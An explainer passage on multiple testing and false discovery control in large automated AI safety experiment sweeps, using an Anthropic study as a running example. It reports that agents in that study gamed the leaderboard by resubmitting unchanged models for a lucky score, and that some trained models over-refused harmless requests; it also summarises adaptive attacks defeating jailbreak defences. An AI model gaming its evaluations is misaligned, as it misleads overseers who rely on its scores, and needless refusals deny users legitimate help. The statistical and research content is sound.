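# Multiple testing and false discovery control in large automated experiment sweeps

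## Why a large sweep produces false improvements

Multiple testing is the statistical problem of running many tests and acting on the ones that come out well. Every measured score contains some noise, and the more scores an experimenter compares, the more likely noise alone is to lift one above the rest. Researchers in medicine and genetics have dealt with this for decades. It now matters for AI safety research too, because AI agents can propose, run and score hundreds of changes to a model within days and keep whichever score best. False discovery control is the general name for methods that make it rare to mistake noise for a real effect.

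A *sweep* is a large set of experiments that compare many *candidates* on the same metric. A candidate is a proposed intervention, such as a training method, dataset, prompt or filter, that has to beat the *incumbent*, the model or method currently in use. The *safety metric* is the score on a benchmark or audit that stands in for safe behaviour in deployment. A *null candidate* does not truly improve that metric, and a *false discovery* is a null candidate that the experimenter declares an improvement.

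Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a sweep of this kind in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set AI agents to reduce ten unwanted behaviours in small open-weight language models, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (caving to a user's mistaken belief). The agents worked on one behaviour at a time. Four agents first surveyed the literature, then five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, repeated the same cycle in parallel. Each read the survey and the leaderboard, wrote up a method, waited for a monitoring model to approve the code, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and sent the result to a separate evaluator. The scores were posted to a forum and leaderboard that all five agents could read before their next proposal. A run ended after 48 hours, or earlier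 if scores stopped rising.

The agents produced 1,601 methods across the ten behaviours, with between 44 and 216 for each. The evaluator scored each method on three to five benchmarks, which averaged about 200 test examples each, though the admission rule allowed as few as 25. It converted each score into the share of "headroom" closed, where headroom is the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, and took the geometric mean of those shares. An agent cost roughly four dollars an hour to run, so cost does little to limit the number of attempts.

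The winning methods closed between 26% and 96% of the headroom. The 82% gain for deception is too large to be luck, and for all ten behaviours the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. But Chen and colleagues point out that the winning score is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores and is therefore "biased upwards". Noise matters even more further down the leaderboard, where neighbouring methods are a few points apart and an agent has to decide which to build on.

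### One noisy comparison

Suppose a model fails on 20% of the items in a 500-item safety benchmark. Those items are a sample of all the prompts the benchmark's makers could have written, and a different sample might have given 19% or 22%. The *standard error* is the typical size of this variation. For pass/fail items it equals $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the failure rate and $n$ is the number of items, which here is 1.8 percentage points. A score falls within two standard errors of its long-run value about 95% of the time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works out this reasoning for language models and recommends reporting the standard error beside every score, which few developers did at the time.

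A comparison involves two scores, and both are noisy. If the candidate and the incumbent answered different sets of 500 items, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 2.5 points. A *paired comparison* reduces this error by using the same items for both models and taking the difference on each one. The same items tend to be hard for both models, and this shared difficulty cancels out. The remaining error depends on how often the models disagree. If they disagree on 20% of the items and neither is better overall, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.20/500}$, or 2.0 points.

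That figure is consistent with real measurements. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. All of Wang's data came from tests of correctness, such as mathematics and coding, so the rule is less certain for safety benchmarks.

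With 200 items instead of 500 and the same rate of disagreement, the standard error rises to 3.2 points. If the untrained model already passes 80% of a benchmark's items, training can add at most 20 points, and one standard error is 16% of that. Combining several benchmarks reduces the noise somewhat.

To decide whether a measured improvement is real, an experimenter starts from the *null hypothesis* that the candidate is no better than the incumbent. The *one-sided p-value* is the probability of measuring an improvement at least this large if the two were equally good. It is one-sided because only improvements count, and a candidate that scores worse is dropped. For pass/fail items, the calculation is the same as for coin tosses. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes it for agents that modify themselves. The experimenter ignores every item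 on which the two models agree and counts how many of the others the candidate wins. A candidate that is no better wins each of these with probability at most one half. If the models disagree on 100 items, 59 wins give a p-value of 0.044 and 58 wins give 0.067. Under the customary threshold of 0.05, the experimenter would declare an improvement only in the first case.

A null candidate that passes the test is a *false positive*. At a threshold of 0.05, about one null candidate in twenty passes. *Power* is the probability that a real improvement of a given size passes, and it depends heavily on the number of items. In one of Miller's examples, a two-sided test at the 5% level requires about 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference four times out of five.

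The Anthropic study's check for damage to general capability had low power. It rejected a method only when the trained model's confidence interval on a capability benchmark lay entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 or 300 items per benchmark, the check could not detect a drop smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, fell for all ten reported methods, including drops of 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, yet all ten passed. Chen and colleagues therefore describe the check as ruling out a collapse, which is weaker than showing that capability stayed the same.

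### Many comparisons

A null candidate tested at the 0.05 level avoids a false positive with probability 0.95. Across $m$ independent tests of null candidates, the chance of at least one false positive is therefore $1 - 0.95^m$, which is 23% for 5 tests, 64% for 20, and more than 99% for 100. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, gives the example of an automated system that tests 2,000 hypotheses overnight, all of them null, and reports about 100 findings.

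The formula assumes independence, but candidates that share their items and their incumbent are not independent. At a threshold of 0.05, the expected number of false positives is 0.05 times the number of null candidates, even when their results are correlated.

### The worked sweep

Real sweeps mix good ideas with useless ones, and nobody knows beforehand which are which. In an invented example, *the worked sweep*, agents propose 1,000 candidates to replace an incumbent that fails on 20% of the items in a 500-item benchmark. A hundred candidates truly cut the failure rate by 4 points, to 16%, and the other 900 have no effect on it. The *base rate*, the share of candidates that truly improve the metric, is 10%. Each candidate's result differs from the incumbent's on 20% of the items, which gives the standard error of 2 points calculated above.

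Under the normal approximation, a p-value below 0.05 requires a measured improvement of at least 1.645 standard errors, or 3.3 points. Five per cent of the null candidates, or 45, reach this threshold by chance. The real candidates have a true improvement of 4 points, only slightly above the threshold, so noise puts many of their measured improvements below it, and about 64 of the 100 pass.

| | Declared an improvement | Not declared | Total |
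|---|---|---|---|
| Real (4 points better) | 64 | 36 | 100 |
| Null (no better) | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 109 | 891 | 1,000 |

Of the 109 declared improvements, 45 are false, or 41%. The test's 5% threshold is the share of null candidates that pass, whereas the 41% is the share of passing candidates that are null. A p-value below 0.05 therefore doesn't mean that a declared improvement has at most a 5% chance of being false. The 41% is so much higher because null candidates outnumber real ones nine to one. If half of the 1,000 candidates had been real, the same test would have passed about 25 null and 319 real ones, and only 7% of the declared improvements would have been false. Sargsyan also obtained a false discovery rate of 41% in a simulation that tested 2,000 hypotheses at a fixed threshold of 0.05, but the match is a coincidence, since the rate depends on the mix of real and null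 effects and on the power of the test.

The worked sweep is optimistic in assuming that the experimenter knows the true standard error. In practice, the usual formula often underestimates it. One reason is that benchmark items frequently come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, and so carry less information than the same number of independent items. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on one popular reading benchmark.

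Grading is another source of false improvements. Many safety benchmarks use a language model as the judge, and Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, showed that the usual error estimates ignore variation from the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt. Adding items in a sense makes the problem worse, because it shrinks the reported error but leaves the error from the judge unchanged. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical reported standard errors are 40 to 60% too small.

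Training adds noise as well. Wang notes that two runs of the same training method with different random seeds can produce models that score differently. A sweep that trains each method once measures only one model per method, and the same method may score better or worse on the next run.

If the true standard error in the worked sweep is 4 points but the experimenter believes it is 2, which is the middle of the 40 to 60% range, the bar stays at 3.3 points. About 21% of the null candidates then clear it. That is about 185 false improvements alongside 57 real ones, so 76% of the declared improvements are false. This assumes that the hidden noise affects each candidate separately. A quirk of the judge that raises or lowers the scores of the candidates and the incumbent alike would cancel out of the comparison and do less damage.

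### Where the false improvements come from

Sun and colleagues trace false promotions (their term for accepting a change that is not a real improvement) to three sources: choosing the best of several candidates, testing repeatedly, and proposing new candidates based on earlier scores. The Anthropic study had all three, and each needs a different remedy.

Choosing the top scorer favours candidates whose scores were raised by noise. With 150 null candidates and a standard error of 2 points, the top scorer will appear to improve by about 5.3 points on average, which is more than the true improvements in the worked sweep. Some of Anthropic's agents tried to exploit this. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, and in 26 of these cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. "It's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model," one agent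 reasoned. Only one cheating attempt, a lucky re-run of a method that already worked, reached the top three of its leaderboard. An unchanged model's score can vary even on the same items, because its sampled answers vary from run to run. In Wang's data, this variation was usually larger than the variation from the choice of questions.

A correction that counts every candidate makes it unlikely that the winner is null, but it does not adjust the winner's inflated score. To do that, the experimenter needs to either measure the winner again on a *holdout* (evaluation data kept out of the search) or use an estimate that accounts for how the winner was chosen.

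Repeated testing is a problem even when nobody picks a single winner, because each test of a candidate with no real effect is another chance of a false positive. The remedy is to require stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. The Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg procedures do this for a finished batch of results, and other procedures handle candidates that arrive one at a time.

Neither kind of correction accounts for adaptive search. Agents that read a leaderboard before each proposal gradually fit their ideas to the peculiarities of the items behind the scores. The Anthropic agents never saw a test example, but they did see the scores, which carry information about the items. A p-value is valid only if the candidate was developed independently of the data used to test it. Otherwise, an experimenter can count the tests correctly and still get the wrong answer. Experimenters can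 either restrict what the agents learn from each evaluation or test on data that played no part in the search. Sargsyan's design does the latter by giving every hypothesis its own validation data, which uses up data quickly.

How much the three sources matter together is an empirical question, and Sun and colleagues ran an experiment on it. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that classifies forest cover. A simple rule promoted the change with the largest measured gain. Over 30 runs with a 2,000-item evaluation set, 75 of about 390 promotions were false, judged on 50,000 separate examples. With 10,000 items it was 71 out of about 426, so five times as much data hardly helped. (Even 50,000 examples cannot settle whether a very small gain is above or below zero, so some of these verdicts are themselves uncertain.)

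A second rule required each change to pass a test at the 0.05 level, with no correction for the number of tests. With 2,000 items, only 4 of its roughly 190 promotions were false, or about 2%, compared with 41% in the worked sweep. This is probably because many of the unsuccessful changes made the classifier worse, and a harmful change has much less than a 5% chance of passing. In the worked sweep, every null candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent, which is the hardest case for the test. The share of promotions that are false under an uncorrected threshold therefore depends heavily on which changes the agents propose.

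## Choosing which error to limit

At a threshold of 0.05, the experimenter in the worked sweep declares 109 improvements, 45 of which are false. Whether that is too many depends on how the experimenter uses the results. Testing all 109 again in a larger experiment would waste some compute on the false ones, but if all 109 go into the next model, it will include 45 changes that do not improve safety and may have effects nobody measured. Statisticians have defined several error rates for such situations, and a procedure that limits one may leave the others high.

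### What each rate measures

Let $V$ be the number of null candidates that the experimenter declares improvements, and $R$ the total number declared. The *per-test error rate* is the probability that a given null candidate is declared an improvement. It does not account for the size of the sweep.

The *family-wise error rate* (FWER) is $P(V \ge 1)$, the probability of at least one false discovery in the set of tests, or "family". Lehmann and Romano (2005), in *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate*, warn that with tens of thousands of tests, limiting the FWER to the usual levels leaves little chance of detecting real effects. They therefore also study $P(V \ge k)$, for experimenters who can accept up to $k-1$ false discoveries.

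The *false discovery proportion* is $V/R$, or zero when $R$ is zero. The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is its expected value, $E[V/\max(R,1)]$. The FDR can be low even when some batches have a high proportion of false discoveries, so Lehmann and Romano also construct procedures that limit $P(V/R > \gamma)$, the probability that the false discovery proportion exceeds a chosen bound $\gamma$.

The table applies these definitions to the worked sweep at three cutoffs. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a 10% FDR limit gives a cutoff near 0.0022, and the Bonferroni correction with a 5% FWER limit gives one of 0.00005. The percentages assume independent results.

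| Cutoff on the p-value | Null candidates accepted | Real candidates accepted | FWER | FDR | Chance that over 10% of those accepted are null |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 45 | 64 | nearly 100% | 41% | nearly 100% |
| 0.0022 | 2 | 20 | 86% | 9% | 38% |
| 0.00005 | 0.05 | 3 | 4% | 1% | 4% |

All these rates treat adopting a useless candidate and adopting a damaging one as the same mistake. A bound on harmful adoptions instead limits the probability of adopting even one candidate whose true effect is a loss larger than some margin $\delta$. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes false from harmful adoptions in systems that modify themselves, defining an adoption as false if its true gain is zero or less and harmful only if that gain is below zero.

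A test for improvement already screens out most candidates that do worse on the metric it uses. If the 900 null candidates in the worked sweep each made the model 4 points worse, the expected number passing at 0.05 would fall from 45 to about 0.1. The test does not screen out harm that the safety metric doesn't measure.

### Matching the rate to the decision

For a shortlist for further study, the FDR is usually the right error rate to limit. At the 0.0022 cutoff, the follow-up team receives about 22 candidates and wastes about two experiments. If follow-up requires few resources, even the 0.05 cutoff may be sensible, because it keeps 64 of the 100 real candidates instead of 20.

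A developer who deploys a set of changes together gets only one batch, so an average over many sweeps is of limited use. With the 0.0022 cutoff, the FDR is 9%, but more than a tenth of the batch is null in 38% of sweeps. A limit on $P(V/R > \gamma)$ fits this decision better. The developer should also test the combined model, since changes that are harmless separately may interact.

The FWER is the natural error rate to limit when a developer ships a single change to a frontier model, because errors cannot average out over a batch. Shipping a declared winner that is null means making a false discovery, so the probability of doing so cannot exceed the FWER. The developer also needs a bound on harm to anything the safety metric does not cover.

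The experimenter has to fix the family of tests and the error rate before seeing results. Lazic (2021), in *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives*, argues that researchers' freedom to choose the rate, the tests to include and the correction makes strong error control hard to achieve in practice. Researchers also disagree about how large the family should be. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) holds that error control should match each claim that researchers formally report, which makes control over the whole collection irrelevant. That seems reasonable for a candidate the experimenter chose in advance, but it doesn't work for one reported because it beat 999 others, since that claim depends on the whole sweep.

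### Diluting the false discovery rate

When agents generate the candidates, they can weaken an FDR limit's protection against false positives by adding near-copies of a method that works. Suppose they add 100 such copies to the worked sweep, all effective enough to be sure to pass. Benjamini–Hochberg loosens its p-value cutoff as more candidates pass, so the copies raise the cutoff from 0.0022 to about 0.014. About 13 null candidates then pass instead of 2, along with 42 of the original effective candidates instead of 20.

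Of the 155 accepted candidates, 8% are null, so the 10% guarantee holds. But the experimenter learns almost nothing from the copies. Among the 55 accepted originals, 13 are null, or about 23%. *Private False Discovery Rate Control* (2015) uses the same mechanism in a proof, where an imagined adversary gives true effects p-values of zero to enlarge the accepted set and raise the cutoffs.

The FDR can be diluted without an adversary. In the Anthropic study, Chen and colleagues found that 98% of the methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of those for power seeking used preference optimisation (training on pairs of better and worse responses). These methods were variants rather than exact copies, but a successful family of variants can have the same effect.

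Dropping the copies afterwards does not necessarily preserve the FDR guarantee. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) proves that a subset of the discoveries keeps the guarantee if the user picks it independently of the p-values, but the proof assumes that every accepted result is equally likely to be null. The copies are all real, so removing them increases the share of nulls among the remaining discoveries.

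*The e-Partitioning Principle of False Discovery Rate Control* (Goeman, de Heide and Solari, 2025) describes a procedure with a stronger guarantee. It returns a collection of acceptable lists and limits the expected value of the highest proportion of false discoveries among them. The experimenter can then choose any list in the collection after seeing the data, but the collection may not include the list without copies. It is simpler to group near-copies before testing and enter each group as one candidate. Controlling the FWER avoids this problem, because if the whole list has at most a 5% chance of containing a false discovery, so does every part of it.

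### Missing a harm

The opposite mistake is to adopt a harmful change because the test for harm was too weak. This could easily happen with the capability gate in the Anthropic study, which let through drops smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points.

IFEval scores fell in all ten runs. If training had no effect on instruction-following and the runs were independent, the chance of this would be about one in a thousand. The runs shared test items, and some shared a target model, so the evidence is weaker than that, but a real loss is still by far the most likely explanation. Scores on the other two capability benchmarks were flat or higher in most runs, eight for MMLU (a test of general knowledge) and seven for GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems), although one GSM8K score fell by 10 points.

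The gate could have been more sensitive. It rejected a method only if two separate confidence intervals did not overlap, which is a much weaker test than a paired comparison on the same items. With 200 items and models that disagree on 20% of them, a one-sided paired test at the 0.05 level would flag any measured drop above about 5 points.

A paired test still assumes that the candidate is harmless until the data show otherwise, so noise helps harmful candidates pass, especially when the experimenter uses few items. *Non-inferiority testing* reverses the burden of proof by taking as its null hypothesis that the candidate is worse by at least a margin $\delta$, the largest loss the experimenter will accept. The candidate passes only if the data reject that hypothesis, which in practice means that the lower confidence bound on its change in score is above $-\delta$.

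This approach requires more data. With 200 items and a 5-point margin, a candidate would have to score about 0.2 points higher than the incumbent to pass. All ten of Anthropic's reported methods would have failed on IFEval, as would about half of all candidates with no true effect. For a harmless candidate to pass 90% of the time, the experimenter needs roughly 700 items with a 5-point margin, or about 4,300 with a 2-point margin. Each additional capability benchmark that a candidate must pass adds another chance of rejecting a harmless one.

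Weak gates like this appear in other studies too. According to *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), systems such as HarnessX and Self-Harness, which rewrite the code and prompts around a language model, screen changes for observed regressions. The paper's own validation rule also accounts for uncertainty in the evaluation.

### Bio-creep

When each candidate that passes a non-inferiority test becomes the next incumbent, small losses can accumulate. Each test allows a loss smaller than the margin relative to the current incumbent, so after enough rounds the model can be far worse than the one that started the sequence. Drug researchers call this *bio-creep*.

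Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, asked how to prevent it in diagnostic software. The US Food and Drug Administration had just proposed letting manufacturers update approved algorithms under a protocol agreed in advance, without a new review each time. In the simulations, an update counted as acceptable if it improved sensitivity (the share of sick patients detected) or specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared) and lowered neither by more than 5 points.

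Feng and colleagues simulated six policies. One approved everything and one kept the first model forever. Two tested acceptability at the 0.05 level, against either the original model or the latest approved one. The remaining two required a candidate to be acceptable relative to every model approved so far, and limited an error rate over a moving window of 15 time points.

For these last two policies, a "bad approval" is an update that is unacceptable relative to any earlier approved model. One policy kept the expected number of bad approvals in the window to at most 0.2. The other limited the ratio of the expected number of bad approvals to one plus the expected number of new "benchmarks", which are models that pass a test of superiority over the previous benchmark. Feng and colleagues avoided dividing by the number of approvals because a manufacturer could add approvals, and so dilute the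 ratio, by alternating between two models that are each acceptable relative to the other.

The table gives sensitivity in three of the scenarios, averaged over 50 simulations. Specificity behaved almost identically.

| Policy | Proposals slowly get worse: final model | Proposals improve, then swing up and down: final model | Each proposal is much better: average over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | not reported | 71.1% | 79.0% |
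| Test against the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Test against the latest | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Limit the count of bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| Limit the ratio | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |
| Keep the first model | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |

In the first scenario, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the two measures swapped roles each time. Testing against the latest model led to about nine such updates being approved on average and a 7-point loss of sensitivity. Testing against the original model prevented that, but in the second scenario it allowed later updates to undo gains the software had already made. The two policies with error control did well in both scenarios, but they approved improvements more slowly when every proposal was good.

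These results depend on a stable environment. In another simulation, where the ranking of models changed over time, the policy that limited the count ended with a sensitivity of 63%, against 77% for keeping the first model. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) therefore limits the average risk of the deployed model instead of counting errors, and lets the model abstain from a prediction for a fixed penalty. Even in a stable environment, the 2019 study's two policies with error control cannot limit errors indefinitely without performing much worse, so Feng and colleagues suggested adding a full review by human experts every couple of years.

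### What strictness costs

The main argument for strict control is that adopted changes accumulate and later work builds on them. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) warns that persistent revisions can spread errors with irreversible consequences. Wu and colleagues note that a developer can often restore an old checkpoint but may not recover the resources spent or the opportunities a different search path offered. In the Anthropic study, agents extended each other's code, and their methods grew more complex during every run. Among methods from the same stage of a run, the more complex ones did not reliably score higher, which suggests some of the added parts were useless.

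The argument against strictly limiting false adoptions is that adopting a useless but harmless change does little damage, while missing a safety improvement may do a great deal. Wu and colleagues simulated 40 rounds of self-modification under two rules. One tested each change at the 0.05 level, and the other limited the total probability of any false adoption to 5%. The stricter rule cut the share of runs with a false adoption from 3–4% to about 0.2%, but at least 98.7% of that reduction came from runs whose only false adoptions were changes with no effect. When the larger possible gains were fairly strong, the stricter rule adopted 5.0 useful changes per run instead of 5.4. When they were weaker, it adopted 0.3 instead of 1.3. Some of that loss came from a test poorly suited to small gains.

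A calculation on the worked sweep shows when each side is right. If each real improvement adopted counts as a gain of 1 and each null candidate adopted as a loss of $c$, the expected net gain is the expected number of real improvements adopted minus $c$ times the expected number of null candidates adopted.

| Cost of one null adoption ($c$) | Cutoff 0.05 | Cutoff 0.0022 (FDR limit) | Cutoff 0.00005 (FWER limit) |
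|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59 | 19 | 3 |
| 3 | −71 | 14 | 3 |
| 20 | −836 | −19 | 2 |

Which of these three cutoffs is best depends on the ratio of the harm from adopting a null change to the benefit of a real improvement. The uncorrected cutoff is best when this ratio is below about 1, the FDR limit when it is between roughly 1 and 9, and the FWER limit when it is higher. These break-even points depend on the base rate. If half the candidates were real improvements, the uncorrected cutoff would beat the 0.0022 cutoff up to a ratio of about 9. The calculation also assumes that the gains from separate changes add up, which is doubtful for 64 changes to the same model.

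The hard part is estimating $c$. Adopting a candidate that is null on the safety metric does little harm only if the candidate is also harmless everywhere else, and the IFEval scores give reason to doubt that. Training that lowers instruction-following by 10 points would be harmful even if it left the safety metric unchanged. An experimenter who has screened every candidate with a proper non-inferiority test can justify a low value of $c$, and therefore a looser cutoff for improvements.

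## How many proposed interventions really work

An experimenter can choose the cutoff and the number of test items, but not the base rate, which largely determines how many of the declared improvements are false. The worked sweep assumes a base rate of 10%, but the rate in a real sweep may be much higher or lower.

### Bayes' rule

*Bayes' rule* turns the probability that a null candidate passes a test into the probability that a passing candidate is null. If $\pi_0$ is the share of candidates that are null and $\alpha$ is the cutoff on the p-value, then

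$$P(\text{null} \mid \text{declared}) = \frac{\alpha\,\pi_0}{\alpha\,\pi_0 + \text{power} \times (1-\pi_0)}.$$

*A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) uses the term "false positive risk" for the probability that a statistically significant result is false. One of its examples is a published website test in which 12 of 75 visitors became customers under a new design, against 3 of 82 under the old one. The p-value was 0.009, but with so few visitors the test had a power of only about 3%. Even if a third of all design changes worked, a significant result from such a test would be false 63% of the time.

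The odds that a declared improvement is false equal the number of null candidates per real one, multiplied by $\alpha$ and divided by the power. In the worked sweep that is 9 × 0.05 / 0.64, or about 0.7 false improvements for every real one. If only 10 of the 1,000 candidates were real, there would be 99 null candidates per real one instead of 9, and the odds would be eleven times as high.

| | 100 real, 900 null | 10 real, 990 null |
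|---|---|---|
| Real candidates declared at 0.05 | 64 | 6 |
| Null candidates declared at 0.05 | 45 | 50 |
| Share of declared improvements that are false | 41% | 89% |
| Power of Benjamini–Hochberg at a 10% FDR limit | 20% | 6% |

The second sweep contains a tenth as many real improvements as the first, but it looks about half as productive because the experimenter sees 56 apparent improvements instead of 109.

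The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps down the share of accepted candidates that are false, but at a base rate of 1% it accepts on average only 0.6 of the 10 real candidates. In more than half of such sweeps, it accepts no candidates. With 1,000 candidates, the procedure always accepts one with a p-value below 0.0001, but this threshold shrinks as the number of candidates grows, so its power would fall below 2% in a much larger sweep with the same base rate.

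More data helps only if the experimenter also tightens the cutoff. With 2,000 items instead of 500, the standard error falls to 1 point and a test at 0.05 detects nearly all of the 10 real candidates. But about 50 null candidates also pass, so 83% of the declared improvements are false. If the cutoff is lowered to 0.001, about 8 real candidates and 1 null candidate pass.

### Success rates in online product tests

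The longest records of base rates come from companies that test changes to their websites on randomly chosen visitors. Kohavi and colleagues collected published success rates, counting a change as a success if the company believed it truly improved its main metric. They consider the rates rough because companies count differently. GrowthBook, which sells software for such tests, lists rates of 33% for Microsoft, 15% for its search engine Bing, and 10% for Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix. If 10% of changes work, tests have 80% power, and a change with no effect has a 2.5% chance of appearing to succeed, then 22% of apparent successes are false.

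At Microsoft, 33% of tested ideas produced a statistically significant gain. Another third made no significant difference, and the last third made the metric significantly worse (Kohavi and Dmitriev, 2016). GrowthBook attributes the high success rate partly to Microsoft's work refining ideas before testing them. Bing's rate may be lower because its engineers had already found the easy improvements.

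The share of candidates with significant wins can differ from the base rate of real improvements, because it includes null changes that won by chance and leaves out real improvements that the test missed. The two are close when the base rate is well above the significance threshold, but not when it is low. In the two versions of the worked sweep, 10.9% of candidates win at 0.05 when the base rate is 10%, and 5.6% win when it is 1%.

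*False Discovery in A/B Testing* estimated that about 70% of 4,964 effects, drawn from 2,766 experiments on a commercial testing platform, were truly null. Of the results significant at the 5% level, between 18% and 25% were false, mostly because so many effects were null rather than because power was low, according to the study. The remaining 30% of effects include changes that did harm, so fewer than 30% were real improvements.

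### Re-tests of published methods

Machine learning researchers rarely publish their failures, so nobody can count successes per proposal in the same way. They do sometimes re-test published methods, which shows how many *declared* improvements hold up. That gives the false positive risk rather than the base rate. The base rate among everything the original researchers tried was presumably lower than the share of declared improvements that hold up.

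Two older re-tests found little real progress. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) compared methods for training networks to place similar images close together. Papers had often reported more than double the accuracy of methods a decade older, but under equal conditions the gains were marginal at best. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) tested many published changes to the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, in one shared codebase. Most did not meaningfully improve performance, and those that did were mostly minor changes or ones originally developed in that codebase.

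*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) re-tested optimizers, the algorithms that update a model's weights during training. Earlier papers had claimed that new optimizers trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. With every optimizer tuned equally carefully, the best ones were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. These optimizers are real improvements, so counting the interventions that have no effect would not reveal that the claimed gains were too large.

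Safety defences have done worse. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in the material a model reads). The papers behind most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Sampling noise can't explain a gap that large. The original tests used weaker attacks, so the defences may really have improved the measured score without providing much protection.

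### Success rates in automated research

*CodeScientist* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generates research ideas about AI agents, writes the code and runs the experiments. A human picked 50 ideas from a larger pool and added brief comments, and the system attempted each idea five times, at an average of about four dollars an attempt. The system reported 19 discoveries from these 250 attempts. Jansen and colleagues judged 6 of them to be at least minimally sound and incrementally new after outside review, code inspection and attempts at replication.

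The acceptable discoveries made up a third of those declared and roughly an eighth of the ideas. Unlike in a sweep, a true but unoriginal result counted as a failure, but human selection and advice helped. Without the human comments, the number of acceptable discoveries fell by about a third. Jansen and colleagues also found that the system's written claims could differ strongly from what its code did, an error that p-values do not account for.

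For comparison, the August 2026 Anthropic study also tested 30 ideas from 28 human safety researchers, covering seven of the ten unwanted behaviours. Chen and colleagues trained a model on each idea with three random seeds. At least one human idea scored above zero and passed the capability check on four of the seven behaviours, while none did on the other three. At least 4 of the 30 ideas therefore succeeded by this standard. The true number is probably higher, because Anthropic's summary of the study reports that the six ideas for deception closed 20% of the gap to a perfect score on average, which is more than one successful idea could have achieved alone.

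An idea that helped on all but one benchmark still scored zero, because the score is a geometric mean over three to five benchmarks. A candidate with no effect can also get a positive score by chance. If the noise in each benchmark is independent, such a candidate beats the untrained model on all three benchmarks one time in eight, and on all five one time in 32. Chen and colleagues caution that a barely positive score is not evidence of a safety gain. On deception, the lowest-ranked method with a positive score behaved worse than the untrained model in a separate audit.

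The agents' own success rate was sometimes much higher. In two larger runs, Chen and colleagues had 12 agents work for a week on ten safety dimensions at once, scored through simulated conversations. All ten dimensions improved in 116 of 340 submissions (34%) on a 32-billion-parameter model and in 141 of 227 (62%) on a 72-billion-parameter model. If the ten scores were independent, a submission with no real effect would improve all of them about once in a thousand tries. The scores aren't independent, because they come from the same conversations, but luck still can't plausibly explain success rates this high. However, some of these gains made the model less helpful. The evaluators rejected 73 of the 340 submissions, 69 of them because the model refused too many harmless requests.

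Those rates measure how often a submission beat the untrained model. Improvements on the best method so far soon became rare. In the 72-billion-parameter run, the best submission came 80 hours before the end, and none of the next 112 beat it.

The base rate of real improvements can be very low when each success becomes the next incumbent. In an experiment by Sun and colleagues, a small language model repeatedly modified a forest-cover classifier. The simplest rule kept the best change in a round whenever its measured gain was positive. With 2,000 test items, it kept an average of 13 changes in 200 rounds, so in about 187 rounds none of up to eight proposals scored above the incumbent. Changes that altered the classifier's answers but not its true accuracy would score higher about half the time, so most of the proposals must have been harmful or left the answers unchanged. Excluding false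 promotions, each run found about 10 real improvements among as many as 1,600 proposals, which is less than 1%. The true share may be somewhat higher because the rule could keep only one change per round.

A base rate of a third or more is therefore plausible when agents apply known techniques to a model that nobody has trained against the target behaviour. For an incumbent that has already been improved many times, the base rate may be closer to 1% than to the worked sweep's 10%.

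### Estimating the base rate from the sweep

An experimenter can also estimate the base rate from the sweep's own p-values. An exactly null candidate is equally likely to produce any p-value between 0 and 1, while real improvements mostly produce p-values near 0. A histogram of the p-values therefore has a flat part, made up mainly of null candidates, and a peak near 0 if some candidates really work.

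The pile-up is easy to see in the worked sweep, where 109 p-values fall below 0.05, compared with about 50 expected from 1,000 null candidates. If only 10 candidates were real, the count would be 56. Chance alone typically moves the count by about 7, so the experimenter couldn't distinguish that sweep from one in which nothing works.

Storey (2002), in *A Direct Approach to False Discovery Rates*, used the flat part instead. His estimator counts the p-values above some value $\lambda$, where few real candidates fall, and scales the count up to the whole range:

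$$\hat{\pi}_0 = \frac{\text{number of p-values above } \lambda}{m\,(1-\lambda)},$$

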